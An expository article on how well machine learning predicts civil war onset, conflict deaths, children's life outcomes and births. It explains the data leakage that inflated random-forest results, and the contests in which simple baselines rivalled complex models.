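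The data came from Håvard Hegre and Nicholas Sambanis, who had compiled one row per country per year from 1945 to 2000. Of the 7,140 rows, 116 record the start of a civil war. The forest could use 90 variables, including income, rough terrain and the share of agricultural exports in the economy. The three regressions, published between 2003 and 2006, used fewer, which their authors had chosen to explain past wars. A logistic regression turns the variables into a probability of war:

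$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b_0 + b_1x_1 + \dots + b_kx_k)}}$$

The formula keeps the estimated risk between 0 and 1. Unless the analyst adds further terms, each variable can only either steadily raise the risk or steadily lower it.

### How a random forest works

A decision tree sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no questions. The first might be whether a country's economy shrank last year, and the next, for countries where it did, whether income is below some level. The splitting continues until each group consists mostly of war starts or mostly of peaceful years. At each step, the computer tries the variables and cut-off points and keeps the question that leaves the purest groups. A common measure of impurity is 2*p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of war starts in a group. A group of 100 country-years with 20 war starts has an impurity of 0.32. If the question about growth divides it into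 25 country-years with 15 war starts and 75 with 5, the average impurity, weighted by group size, falls to 0.21.

A single large tree overfits badly, because its last questions separate a few rows by chance differences. A random forest averages many trees that differ from one another:

1. The computer draws a random sample of the rows with replacement, so some rows appear several times and about 37 percent not at all.
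2. It grows a tree on this sample, but at each question it considers only a random handful of the variables. With 90 variables the usual handful is nine.
3. It repeats both steps, often 1,000 times.
4. For a new country-year, the forecast is the share of trees that place it among the wars.

If each tree's forecast has variance σ² and any two trees' forecasts have correlation ρ, the average of *B* trees has variance

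$$\rho\sigma^2 + \frac{1-\rho}{B}\sigma^2.$$

Growing more trees shrinks only the second term. The random handful of variables is meant to reduce the first by making the trees less alike, which lowers ρ.

A random forest can detect that a recession raises the risk of war only in poor countries, or only past a certain depth, without the researcher specifying either pattern in advance. This flexibility requires more data. The dataset has thousands of rows, but a model can learn what precedes a war only from the 116 in which one starts.

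### Accuracy when wars are rare

A model that forecasts peace for every country in every year is right in 98.4 percent of these rows but useless. *Seeing the Forest through the Trees* (Muchlinski, Siroky and colleagues, 2018), the 2016 team's reply to critics, points out that logistic regression reached its high accuracy by predicting no wars.

One remedy is down-sampling, or training on roughly as many peaceful years as war years. This gives wars more weight in the model, but it also makes the forecast probabilities of war too high. Wang (2018), in *Comparing Random Forest with Logistic Regression for Predicting Class-Imbalanced Civil War Onset*, found that the forest's average forecast probability of war was 33.6 percent, although wars began in 1.6 percent of the rows. That average implies about 2,400 wars, when there were 116. An aid agency could use such a forest to rank countries by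 risk, but not to tell a donor how likely a war was.

The 2016 comparison therefore rested on the AUC, which depends only on how a model ranks the cases. In cross-validation, the random forest scored 0.91 and the three regressions scored 0.77, 0.80 and 0.82.

A model with a high AUC can still raise many false alarms. Suppose a model catches 80 percent of the war starts and wrongly flags 10 percent of the peaceful years. In this dataset it would issue about 93 correct warnings and 702 false ones. The area under the precision-recall curve (PR-AUC) reflects these false alarms because it tracks the share of warnings that are correct as the model catches more of the wars. Guessing scores about 0.016 here. Wang compared the forest with boosted trees, which are built in sequence, with each new tree fitted to reduce the errors of the earlier ones. The AUCs were close, at 0.91 for the forest and 0.94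 for two kinds of boosted trees, but the PR-AUC was 0.14 for the forest and 0.32 and 0.36 for the boosted trees. All of these models' scores were too high because of data leakage that nobody had yet noticed.

### What the critics found in the code

In *Adventures in Replication*, Gill (2019), the editor of *Political Analysis*, describes how the journal received two independent critiques in 2017. It printed both, along with the team's reply.

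Wang first pointed out that the area under the forest's published curve was 0.97, not the 0.91 given in the text. The team had tuned the forest with cross-validation, but had then trained it on the whole dataset and plotted its forecasts for the same rows. The claim that the forest predicted nearly every war onset came from another plot made the same way. In cross-validation, the forest missed a substantial number of onsets.

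The other critique came from Neunhoeffer and Sternberg, in *How Cross-Validation Can Go Wrong and What to Do About it*. To test the effect of tuning and scoring with the same folds, they simulated 2,000 rows, 5 percent of them events, with 90 predictors that were pure noise. A valid test of a random forest on these data gives an AUC near 0.5, as their correct procedures did. Down-sampling before dividing the rows into folds gave much higher scores, because the test folds then contained as many events as non-events, which makes events far easier to find than in real life. Reporting the tuned model's score on its own training data inflated the result even more. When they applied that last procedure to the civil war data, the forest had a PR-AUC of 0.43. The same model scored 0.07 when trained on the years to 1989 and tested on 1990 to 2000.

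Both critiques also questioned the article's most striking test, in which the random forest reportedly predicted nine of twenty wars after 2000. The posted code drew 737 probabilities at random from the forecasts for earlier years and matched them to the post-2000 outcomes, without applying the forest to those years.

In their reply, Muchlinski and his co-authors said that a team member had posted the wrong files and then lost part of the original data and code. They rebuilt the test, got similar results and stood by their findings. They also objected that 1989 was a bad year to split the data, because the end of the Cold War changed the pattern of civil wars. That may explain part of the fall to 0.07, but a forecaster working in 1989 would have faced the same change.

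The reply cited as support Wang's replication and a 2017 article by Michael Colaresi and Zuhaib Mahmood, who had also found that random forests beat logistic regression. Both had used the version of the dataset that the 2016 team released, in which a program had already filled in the missing values, so neither was independent evidence.

### How filled-in values gave away the outcome

Many country-years lack some figures, which researchers usually estimate from the rest of the data, a process called imputation. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, found that the 2016 team had imputed the training and test data together. The appendix to an earlier version, Kapoor and Narayanan (2022), *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, explains how this leaked the outcome being predicted.

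The imputation program used the outcome, whether a war began, to help fill in missing values. Suppose the growth figure is missing for a country where war began in 2003. In the earlier data, wars tended to start in shrinking economies, so the program will fill in a negative figure, and the forest will then "forecast" the war from it. In the test data for the years after 2000, more than 95 percent of the values were missing, and 70 of the 90 variables had no values at all, so the program had supplied almost all the data the forest used for its forecasts.

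The share of agricultural exports in the economy was one of the forest's most important variables. Its values for war years and peaceful years overlapped heavily in the real data but not at all in the filled-in data, where the values for peaceful years sat in a narrow band. A forest can learn that a value inside the band means peace, while a logistic regression can only treat higher values as steadily safer or steadily riskier. The leak inflated the regressions' scores too, but by less.

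Kapoor and Narayanan reproduced the effect in a simulation with a single predictor, whose average was somewhat higher in war years. With complete data, no model could classify more than about 69 percent of the simulated rows correctly. As they deleted more of the values and filled them in jointly, the forest's apparent accuracy rose.

### Twelve papers re-examined

To see how far the problem extended, Kapoor and Narayanan searched for work on predicting civil war published between 2016 and early 2021. Of the 124 papers they found, 15 predicted civil war and tested the forecasts on separate data, and 12 of those shared complete code and data. They found errors in four of those 12, the only four that claimed complex machine-learning models beat logistic regression. Three of the four are described above, and the other is a 2019 article by Aaron Kaufman, Peter Kraft and Maya Sen.

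| Study | Measure | Best machine-learning model, as published | Best regression, as published | Best machine-learning model, corrected | Best regression, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muchlinski's team (2016), years after 2000 | AUC | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Colaresi and Mahmood | AUC | 0.91 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| Wang | AUC | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Kaufman, Kraft and Sen | Accuracy | 0.990 | 0.987 | 0.974 | 0.972 |

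The corrected row for Wang comes from ordinary cross-validation, which mixes earlier and later years in the training and test sets. When Kapoor and Narayanan trained on the years before 1988 and tested on later ones, the regression scored higher, 0.80 against 0.77. The 2016 team's random forest scored 0.78 when rerun with cross-validation on properly imputed data, below the best regression's 0.81.

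Kaufman and his co-authors included several variables that encoded the outcome, such as the estimated duration of the war, which is blank when there is no war. They predicted whether a war was under way, not whether one would start, and compared their models with a baseline that always forecast peace, which was right 86.1 percent of the time. A baseline that repeats last year's outcome is right 97.5 percent of the time, because wars often continue from one year to the next. After correction, none of the models beat that baseline.

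These results remove the evidence that forests have a large advantage over regressions, but they do not show that forests are worse. The corrected figures for the first study are especially weak evidence. Because 95 percent of the test values were missing, the figures are a poor guide to how a forest would do with real data, and Kapoor and Narayanan did not endorse that dataset. The test also contained only 19 war starts, which gives an AUC of 0.64 a standard error of about 0.07. The gap of 0.04 between forest and regression is well within that error.

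The whole field has few wars to work with, and nine of the 12 papers gave no uncertainty estimate or significance test for their comparisons. In one of the nine, Robert Blair and Nicholas Sambanis reported an AUC of 0.85 for a model built on theories of how conflicts escalate. Only 11 of the 15,744 rows they tested it on contained the start of a war. Kapoor and Narayanan calculated a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.66 to 0.95 for that AUC and found that it did not differ significantly from the AUC of any of the four rival models.

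### Eight types of leakage

From reviews of errors in other disciplines, Kapoor and Narayanan drew up a list of eight types of leakage in three groups:

| Group | Type | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Training and test data are not kept apart | No test set | The 2016 plot scored the forest on the rows used to train it |
| | Preparing both together | A program fills in missing values using all rows and the outcome |
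| | Choosing features on both | An analyst keeps the 20 features that correlate best with the outcome in the whole dataset, and only then sets aside test rows |
| | Duplicates | Copies of one record fall on both sides of the split |
| The model uses features it should not have | Illegitimate features | A model predicts high blood pressure from prescriptions for blood-pressure drugs |
| The test cases differ from those the claim is about | Time | Shuffling puts 1995 in the training data and 1980 in the test data |
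| | Dependence | A model meant for new patients is tested on other tissue images from the patients it was trained on |
| | Biased sampling | A study of autism diagnosis leaves out the borderline cases, which are the hardest |

Code can prevent the first group fairly mechanically by setting the test rows aside before any other step. Preventing the other two groups requires knowledge of the subject, because only someone who knows how the blood-pressure records came about, or when a statistic was published, can tell whether a forecaster would have had the information. Models pretrained on text written after the forecast date can leak future information into a test, just as revised statistics can.

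The problem reaches well beyond political science. Kapoor and Narayanan's Princeton University web page, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, listed 648 affected papers in 30 fields in May 2024, up from 294 in 17 fields in their 2023 article. The list collects what others have published, so the increase reflects more reviews as well as more errors, and the list can't be used to estimate how common leakage is. One review of legal research found 156 of 171 papers affected, while one in medicine found three of 15. The overall count is probably low because most reviewers read only the papers, not the code.

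### The VIEWS contests

A forecast made before the event cannot leak the outcome. The Violence Early Warning System (VIEWS), a project based at the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) and Uppsala University, has run two contests for such forecasts. Some governments and United Nations bodies consult its regular forecasts when they plan.

In the first contest, teams forecast how the monthly number of deaths in African conflicts would change between October 2020 and March 2021. The organisers were encouraged by the result. PRIO's *The Results of a Prediction Competition Suggest the Fog of War Can Be Partially Lifted* described complex models with hundreds of parameters as perhaps the best individual tools for predicting conflict deaths. A simple ensemble of the entries also did better than the average entry. But Hegre, Vesco and colleagues (2025), in *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction challenge*,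 report that on common measures most of the models did worse than a baseline that always forecast no change. Both accounts can be true, because the best entry, or an ensemble that beats the average entry, may still not beat the baseline. The comparison with the baseline matters more to a planner, who could use the no-change forecast for free.

The organisers blamed part of this on the task. A single number is a poor forecast when most months have no deaths and a few have thousands. For example, a forecast that gives a 99 percent chance of no deaths and a 1 percent chance of 120 averages 1.2 deaths, and so does one that gives a 40 percent chance of none and a 60 percent chance of two. An aid agency would prepare for them differently.

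For the second contest they therefore asked teams for probability forecasts of the number of deaths each month in armed conflicts involving a state, as recorded by the Uppsala Conflict Data Program. Teams could forecast for every country, for squares about 55 kilometres wide across Africa and the Middle East, or for both. Deaths were zero in 87 percent of country-months and 99 percent of square-months. Each forecast was a set of draws, such as 1,000 possible death counts, and the main score was the CRPS.

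Thirteen teams submitted 24 entries, including random forests that used topics from news articles, neural networks of the kind used in modern language models, Bayesian count regressions, and a method that searches past conflicts for similar sequences of violence. None was an agent-based model. The live forecasts covered July 2024 to June 2025, and teams could use data only up to April 2024. They also submitted forecasts for 2018 to 2023, made as if each year had not yet happened.

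The organisers began with two baselines, one that always forecast zero deaths and one centred on the last observed value. On the scoring committee's advice, they later added a family of baselines called "Conflictology", but kept it out of the official scoring because entrants had not known about it from the start. Its basic version treats the death counts of the past 12 months as 12 equally likely outcomes for every month ahead. If a country's last 12 months had 0, 0, 3, 0, 12, 5, 0, 0, 40, 8, 0 and 2 deaths, the forecast is a 50 percent chance of no deaths and a one-in-twelve chance of 40. *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees* (2025), which describes one team's entry, explains that a variant for the small squares adds the histories of the eight neighbouring squares, giving 108 outcomes instead of 12.

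In February 2025 PRIO announced that Conflictology led the rankings for both countries and squares. For countries, the closest competitors were a Markov model, which estimates how countries move between states such as peace and war, and a Bayesian count regression. For squares, the closest were the tree-based models described in *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees*. These rankings were provisional, because the organisers could have scored at most seven of the twelve months by then and left the full evaluation until after the window had closed. They still show that Conflictology, a rule anyone could compute in a spreadsheet, was at least competitive with the best entries.

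Recent violence may contain most of the information available for forecasting conflict. *Next-Generation Conflict Forecasting* (2025) gives further evidence of this. It describes a neural network that used only the pattern of past violence, without political or economic variables. The network's average precision, a measure close to PR-AUC, was higher than that of the 2020 VIEWS system, which used many such variables. Both models beat a no-change baseline on most measures. This test used past data and an old version of VIEWS, so it is weaker evidence than a live contest.

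### What the contest score rewards

If a country has had no conflict deaths for 12 months, Conflictology forecasts peace with certainty, so it can never warn of a new war. The main score hardly penalises this defect.

Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that war breaks out in a peaceful country and kills 500 people in a month. A forecast of certain peace has an expected CRPS of 0.01 × 500, or 5, while a forecast that gives the true odds scores 4.95. In general, if the chance of war is *p* and the number of deaths is *D*, the expected scores are *pD* and *p*(1 − *p*)*D*. Giving the true odds therefore improves the score by only a fraction *p*, which shrinks as war becomes rarer.

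A few places also dominate the average. *Dynamic Attention (DynAttn)* (2025), which presents another forecasting model, reports that from August 2024 to July 2025 Ukraine had 57,166 deaths and Israel and Palestine together had 17,427, while about 60 percent of countries had none. A model that is slightly better on Ukraine can therefore get a better average score than one that is much better at spotting trouble in quiet countries. For a war already under way, the past 12 months are a good guide to the next few.

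The organisers knew that the CRPS had limits and added two other scores. One groups death counts into ranges and is based on the probability that the forecast gave to the range that occurred. In the example of the 1 percent war, a correct warning would improve the expected value of this score by about 18 percent. The best model can therefore depend on which score the organisers put first, and a humanitarian agency that mainly wants notice of new wars would have reason to choose a different score from an agency that plans deliveries to existing war zones. Even with the added scores, the organisers found that very sophisticated models tend to fail to predict outbreaks of conflict in previously peaceful places.

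### Errors that readers could not see

Neunhoeffer and Sternberg found the problems in the 2016 article only when they compared it with the code. Kapoor and Narayanan concluded that nobody could have caught any of the errors in the four papers by reading the papers alone. Peer reviewers usually have only the paper. Kapoor and Narayanan could not check three of the 15 studies that met their criteria, because those studies did not share complete code and data.

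Sharing did not expose the imputation error quickly, though. The error persisted through two published critiques and a reply, and was still in the revised code when Kapoor and Narayanan found it. Sharing also helped to spread the error, because the two follow-up studies used the shared, filled-in dataset. A researcher who reuses a prepared file needs the raw data and the script that produced the file, because the leak may have occurred during its preparation.

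Kapoor and Narayanan propose that researchers fill in a form with 21 questions about how they separated the data, why each feature is legitimate and whether the test cases match the claim. Correct answers would have revealed each of the errors in the four papers. Reviewers cannot verify the answers without the code.

The VIEWS organisers avoided the problem for part of their contest by publishing the entries on a public dashboard in the summer of 2024 (PRIO, 2024). Anyone could compare these forecasts with the deaths recorded afterwards, without checking the code. The forecasts for 2018 to 2023 lack this protection because entrants could already look up the outcomes, yet the scoring committee planned to give them about the same weight as the live forecasts. One year of live data is not much to judge by, and a live test of forecasts for the start of civil wars would take far longer. The 1945–2000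 dataset contains 116 such onsets, about two a year, so a test with even 20 would take about a decade.

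## Life outcomes: thousands of variables against four

Entrants to the VIEWS contest forecast months that had not happened yet. In the Fragile Families Challenge, run in 2017 by researchers led from Princeton University, entrants predicted survey answers that had already been collected but that only the survey team had seen. The answers described how teenagers and their families were faring, and entrants could use nearly 13,000 variables about the child's first nine years. The contest tested whether machine learning with these variables could beat a regression with four.

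### The Fragile Families Challenge

The Fragile Families and Child Wellbeing Study follows thousands of children born in large American cities around 2000, and deliberately includes a high share with unmarried parents. Interviewers visited or called families at the child's birth and at ages 1, 3, 5, 9 and 15. They questioned mothers and fathers and, as the children grew, teachers, other caregivers and the children themselves. They also tested vocabulary and reading and recorded the state of the home. By 2020, researchers had published more than 750 journal articles using these data.

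When the team had collected the age-15 answers but not yet released them, Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*, used the interval to run the contest. Entrants received 12,942 variables from the first nine years for 4,242 families. They had to predict six outcomes at age 15:

- the child's grade point average, on a scale from 1 to 4
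- the child's grit, a measure of perseverance
- the household's material hardship, such as going hungry or missing rent for lack of money
- whether the household had been evicted
- whether the child's main caregiver had been laid off
- whether that caregiver had taken part in job training

Entrants also received the outcomes for half the families, to train their models. The organisers used another eighth of the families for a public leaderboard and kept the remaining three eighths as holdout data until the contest closed. They received 457 applications and valid predictions from 160 teams.

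This design is called the common task method. An organiser sets the data, the outcome and the error measure, lets entrants use any technique, and scores them all on cases they have not seen. Analysts therefore cannot choose their own target, sample or metric, as they still can with a scripted pipeline. Overfitting cannot explain high scores on unseen cases, and when all the teams score low, the reason cannot be one team's weak method.

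The contest was easier than real forecasting, however, because entrants could learn from the age-15 outcomes of other families. Similarly, the labour ministry's random split let the lasso learn about a recession from other districts. Salganik and colleagues note that predicting outcomes at age 15 from data on the first nine years alone would be harder.

### Scores barely above a four-variable regression

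The best holdout R-squared was about 0.2 for material hardship and grades and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. For grades, the best model had a typical error (RMSE) of about 0.59 grade points, compared with about 0.65 from always predicting the average.

Roughly 6 percent of the holdout families had been evicted. If a model's probabilities are right on average, an R-squared of 0.05 means that it gave the evicted families an average risk of about 11 percent and the others about 6 percent. A housing agency could not use such forecasts to identify the families about to lose their homes, although modest accuracy can be enough for some decisions.

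The organisers' baseline was a linear regression for the three outcomes measured on a scale and a logistic regression for the three yes-or-no outcomes. It used four variables that a specialist picked: the mother's race or ethnicity, marital status and education at the child's birth, and the outcome itself, or something close to it, at age 9. The best submissions, many of them complex machine-learning models, did only slightly better than this baseline, and many others did worse. The organisers picked the best of 160 entries using the same holdout data on which they reported its score. This biases the winning score upward, though they judged the effect small.

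The teams prepared the data and built their models in very different ways, but their predictions were similar. For every outcome, the two most different submissions were closer to each other than the best submission was to the truth. Averaging the submissions therefore gave no substantial gain.

The errors depended far more on the family than on the method. Every team predicted most children's outcomes well and a few badly, mainly the unusually high or low ones. Data that carry little information about an outcome produce this pattern. With an R-squared of 0.19, the best predictions of grades should have a standard deviation of only about 0.28 points, compared with 0.65 for the real grades. A sensible model will therefore hardly ever predict a very low grade average, even though some children will have one.

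### Why thousands of variables added so little

Many of the variables carry the same information. A mother's education is related to her income, her neighbourhood, the books in the home and the child's test scores, so each further variable adds less than its own correlation with the outcome suggests. Suppose *k* features each have a correlation *r* with grades and a correlation ρ with one another. A linear regression that knew the right coefficients would reach

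$$R^2 = \frac{k r^2}{1 + (k-1)\rho}.$$

With *r* = 0.3 and ρ = 0.5, one feature gives an R-squared of 0.09, four give 0.144, and no number of features can give more than 0.18. If the features were unrelated to one another, four would give 0.36. The real variables are not so uniform, but correlations among them can likewise let a short regression predict nearly as well as a long one.

Only 1,165 training families had a usable grade average, or about one family for every eleven features. Nearly three quarters of the entries in the data were also blank, because families missed interviews or a question did not apply to them. If 500 uncorrelated features each shifted grades by 0.02 standard deviations, together they would explain 20 percent of the variance. But the standard error of each coefficient would be nearly 0.03, so a model would forecast better by dropping any one of these features than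 by estimating its effect. Ridge regression would recover only part of the 20 percent.

More flexible models make this worse. *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks* (Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues, 2023) describes an expert who cuts the list to 1,000 features and allows any two of them to interact. The expert's model would still have 500,500 parameters, 1,000 for single features and 499,500 for pairs. Machine learning can find a simple approximation to such a model, but it can't reliably estimate the parameters that matter.

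The other reasons concern information that no model had. The data left out genetic and geographic information to protect the families' privacy, and other causes arose only after the child was nine.

### What happened to the children the models got wrong

In *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (2024), Lundberg and colleagues investigated what the best model had missed. They interviewed 73 people in 40 of the holdout families, in three cities, and chose mostly children whose grades had been far above or far below the prediction. The lead interviewer in each conversation did not know the child's grades.

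The researchers describe two children, under the invented names Bella and Charles, whose lives later changed in ways that nobody could have measured at age 9. Bella had married parents with steady jobs, but her father died after the age-9 interview, and she later dropped out of high school. Charles attended school online, and in the term that the survey asked about he had moved his desk to the basement, where he played video games. The model predicted a grade average of 3.15, and he reported 1.75. His grades recovered when his mother found out.

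In other cases, the information existed at the time. Lola's mother was involved in dangerous illegal activity, but an elderly neighbour looked after Lola before school, and her grandparents gave her an address near a better school. Lola reported a grade average of 3.75, against a prediction of 3.04. Hennessey had told interviewers at age 9 that she was "not very close" to her mother, the lowest of four answers. That answer could not distinguish a cool relationship from hers, in which the two physically fought and her mother sometimes called the police. Her average was 1.25, and the model predicted 2.71.

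The researchers group the three terms of the bias and variance formula into two kinds of error. Irreducible error, their name for noise, occurs because people who look identical in the data can have different outcomes, as Charles and other children with the same answers did. Learning error combines bias and variance, and comes from the gap between the model's prediction and the true average outcome for people with the same data.

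The effect of collecting more data depends on whether it adds families or questions. More families would reduce learning error but leave irreducible error unchanged. More questions per family would reduce irreducible error but could raise learning error, because researchers would be fitting a larger model to the same number of families. Surveys have to trade off more families against more questions because following each family for years is expensive.

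The interviews show that all of these causes occur, but not how much each one contributes, and Lundberg and colleagues did not estimate what share of the error was irreducible. They looked hardest at the extreme cases, and people can find a plausible explanation for almost any result after the event. The interviews did not turn up a short list of extra questions that would have greatly improved the predictions, which counts against the idea that the survey had overlooked something important.

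In *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction* (2024), Jiani Yan and Charles Rahal object to the word "irreducible". They argue that an outcome is hard to predict only relative to the information someone has, so researchers cannot declare it unpredictable in itself. Lundberg and colleagues would accept much of this, because the irreducible part in their definition changes with the features. The disagreement matters for interpreting low scores. The holdout R-squared of 0.19 for grades applies to that survey and a six-year gap, and better measurements could raise it.

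### A second contest, with millions of cases

Small samples may be the main reason for the Challenge's low scores, in which case more data would reduce learning error. Sivak, Pankowska and colleagues (2024) mention this explanation in *Combining the strengths of Dutch survey and register data* and present a Dutch contest, PreFer, that could test it. Entrants used data up to 2020 to predict which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have a new child between 2021 and 2023.

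Entrants worked with two data sources. The LISS panel, a survey, had more than 30,000 variables, including health, values, relationships, and whether and when people hoped to have a child. So many respondents had dropped out that the outcome was known for only 1,382 people, 987 of them in the training data. The other source, the country's administrative registers, covers the full target population of about 5.9 million. The registers record income, jobs, education, housing and partnerships, and link people to their relatives, neighbours and colleagues, but contain no opinions or intentions.

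More than 150 people took part in 2024. *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) reports on 69 valid models for the survey and 11 for the registers.

The organisers ranked the models by the F1 score, which combines two rates. Precision is the share of predicted births that happened, and recall is the share of actual births that the model predicted:

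$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

F1 is 1 for perfect forecasts and low whenever precision or recall is low, so a model cannot score well by predicting no births.

| Model | Data | Precision | Recall | F1 | Holdout R-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six basic facts, such as age, education and number of children | Registers | 0.49 | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
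| The same | Survey | 0.39 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| Stated intention to have a child | Survey | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.38 |
| Best model | Registers | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.35 |
| Best model | Survey | 0.91 | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.53 |

The best F1 scores were about three times those of the basic-facts baseline, but this exaggerates the gain, because the baselines predicted a birth only when its probability passed 50 percent, while several teams adjusted the threshold to get the highest F1. R-squared does not depend on a threshold, and on the register data it rose from 0.15 to 0.35.

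Only 38 percent of the survey models beat the tougher baseline, which uses people's stated intentions alone. The best model raised F1 from 0.64 to 0.76, but its 95 percent confidence interval is wide (0.68 to 0.83) because the holdout set had only 395 people.

These forecasts are more accurate than those in the Fragile Families Challenge, although predicting births over three years is a different task from predicting grades six years later. Their accuracy is still modest, since even the best survey model missed a third of the people who had a child, and nearly half of the births the register model predicted did not happen. Like the Fragile Families teams, the entrants could also train on outcomes from the years they were predicting, which a forecaster at the end of 2020 could not have done.

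One source of data leakage may remain in the registers. Statistics Netherlands infers which unmarried people live together partly from whether they later have a child, so a few records for 2020 may reflect births in early 2021. Excluding the people this could affect lowered the best model's F1 score only from 0.59 to 0.58.

### How much the sample size mattered

Sivak and colleagues retrained the best register model on samples of different sizes. Its F1 was 0.50 when trained on only as many people as were in the survey and 0.59 when trained on about four million, with marginal gains beyond about 100,000. Small samples therefore reduce accuracy, and the Fragile Families teams had at most about 2,000 training families. But the register model was still far from accurate when trained on four million people.

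The survey model's accuracy improved little with data on more than about 1,000 people, though the researchers could test only up to 1,688. But adding the register model's probabilities to the survey model raised its F1 from 0.63 to 0.68, partly because the register model had learned patterns from millions of people.

The survey model's F1 score was 0.76 and the register model's was 0.59, but this gap overstates the survey's advantage. People who had a child before dropping out of the survey were counted as having a birth, while people who dropped out childless had no known outcome, so births made up 22 percent of the survey cases and 15 percent of the register cases. F1 tends to be higher when the outcome is more common, and with the shares equalised, the survey model scored 0.63. When both models predicted the same people, the survey model had a mean squared error of 0.09 and the register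 model 0.12. Sivak and Stulp (2026), in *Are births predictable with linked survey and register data?*, call the survey's advantage slight and doubt that small samples are the main reason for modest accuracy.

More complex methods did not help either. One team turned each person's register data into a short written biography and trained a large language model on the biographies. Another trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, on about 19 million life histories. Both scored 0.57, below the 0.59 of a boosted-tree model with about 100 variables chosen by hand. Most of the language model's score came from a boosted-tree model's predicted probability, which the team had included in each biography. The secure computing system limited the length of the biographies and the computing time, so these scores do not show how well such models perform in general.

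### Variables chosen by theory and by algorithm

Stork Oracle, the team that won the survey contest, used theories of why people have children to pick 86 variables and fitted boosted trees to them. Another team trained similar software on every usable variable from 2017 to 2020. The theory-based model scored 0.76 and the data-driven one 0.71, with overlapping confidence intervals.

The difference owes as much to careful preparation as to theory. In the first round, Stork Oracle's model used hand-picked variables and scored 0.68, less than the data-driven model later did. The team then tripled its training rows by also using births from 2018 to 2020, with every feature dated three years earlier, and reached 0.70. Adding answers from respondents' partners raised the score to 0.72, and further partner data and retuning raised it to 0.76. An algorithm can only use the columns it receives, so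 it takes an analyst who knows that couples decide together to think of linking partners.

Another entrant ran an automatic procedure on more than 1,000 variables, hoping to find unknown influences on fertility. His model scored 0.72, but he reported that he had learned nothing new from the variables it selected.

Both approaches depended heavily on the questions about intentions. Without them, the winning model's score fell from 0.76 to 0.65 and the data-driven model's from 0.71 to 0.54, and tens of thousands of other variables did not make up for the loss.

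### How accurate the best possible forecast could be

The role of chance is easier to estimate for births than for school grades, because doctors know roughly how likely a couple is to conceive in a given month at each age and how often a pregnancy ends in a live birth. Sivak and colleagues used these figures to simulate people whose only relevant traits were age, partnership and a fixed intention to have a child or not. Each simulated couple that wanted a child tried every month, and chance decided when they conceived and whether the pregnancy lasted. The simulation is not an agent-based model, because the couples did not influence one another.

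The researchers then fitted a regression using all three traits as predictors. Its remaining errors were due to chance alone, so its score is a ceiling under these assumptions. For the survey, the ceiling on F1 is about 0.94 if contraceptive failure causes 1 percent of births and about 0.86 if it causes 17 percent, the estimated share of unplanned births in the Netherlands.

The best survey model scored 0.76, below both ceilings. Biological chance therefore accounts for between a quarter and three fifths of its distance from a perfect score. The rest is due to missing information, imperfect methods, and kinds of chance that the simulation leaves out, such as a breakup or a job loss. The true ceiling is probably lower, because in real life people change their minds and partners disagree. But some of what counts as chance here might become predictable with better medical data.

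### Individual births and national birth rates

The chance events that make one person's life hard to predict almost cancel out in a national total. If each of 5.9 million people independently had a 15 percent chance of having a child, luck would move the national share by only about 0.015 percentage points. A ministry can use such a total to plan school places without knowing who will have the children. National forecasts still go wrong because some changes, such as a general move towards having children later, affect many people at once and do not cancel out.

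*Anticipating Continued Global Fertility Decline via Neural Forecasting* (Ciganda, Morini and colleagues, 2026) forecasts the total fertility rate, the number of children a woman would have if a given year's birth rates applied throughout her life. The researchers trained a small neural network, NeuralTFR, on the fertility histories of 230 countries and territories. The network uses twelve years of past fertility to forecast the next fifteen, and has no data on incomes, education or policy. The researchers made forecasts from 1995, 2000 and 2006, using only observations up to each date, and compared them with later figures for 144 populations.

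| Model | How it forecasts | Median error |
|---|---|---|
| Drift, a baseline | Extends each country's own recent trend | 12.60% |
| Linear regression | Relates future fertility in a straight line to the current level and the last three yearly changes | 9.71% |
| BayesTFR, the United Nations' model | Assumes that fertility declines and then moves towards a long-run level | 8.96% |
| NeuralTFR | Learns any pattern in the pooled histories | 8.37% |
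| Spline regression | Uses the same inputs as the linear regression, but lets the slope change between low and high values | 8.30% |

Each error is a percentage of the average of the forecast and the outcome. Overall, the network's lead over the United Nations' model could be due to chance, but it was clearer where fertility was already below 1.5 births per woman.

The researchers designed the spline by studying the network. They gave NeuralTFR invented histories that reached the same fertility level by falling, staying level or recovering, and found that its forecasts depended mainly on the current level. Fertility tended to rise slightly from the lowest levels and fall from higher ones, while the recent trend affected the size of the movement more than its direction. The spline, a regression made of connected straight lines, can express this pattern, and its slopes are easy to read. The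 researchers had also checked altered histories against real outcomes before settling on this design, which may have helped the spline a little. The network's 95 percent prediction intervals were still slightly better.

In 2023, 44 of 130 populations had fewer than 1.5 births per woman. NeuralTFR and the spline both forecast an increase by 2038, to 58 and 50 respectively, while the official United Nations forecast is a slight fall, to 42. The United Nations' model includes a recovery in fertility that its designers first estimated from 21 countries, 19 of them European, and most such recoveries have since reversed.

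All three models forecast that fertility in Hong Kong, Macao, Taiwan and South Korea would rise from very low levels after 2006, but it fell further. Since NeuralTFR and the spline use only past birth rates, neither can estimate the effect of a new child allowance.

### Three readings of the gap

Salganik and colleagues asked how hundreds of articles could have produced understanding from data that predicted so little, and offered three possible answers. The first is that social scientists understand child development poorly, if prediction is the test of understanding. The second is that prediction is a bad test, because researchers can describe a gap between groups or estimate the effect of a cause without being able to forecast any one person's outcome. The third is that the existing understanding is correct but incomplete, because it lacks a theory of why lives are hard to predict.

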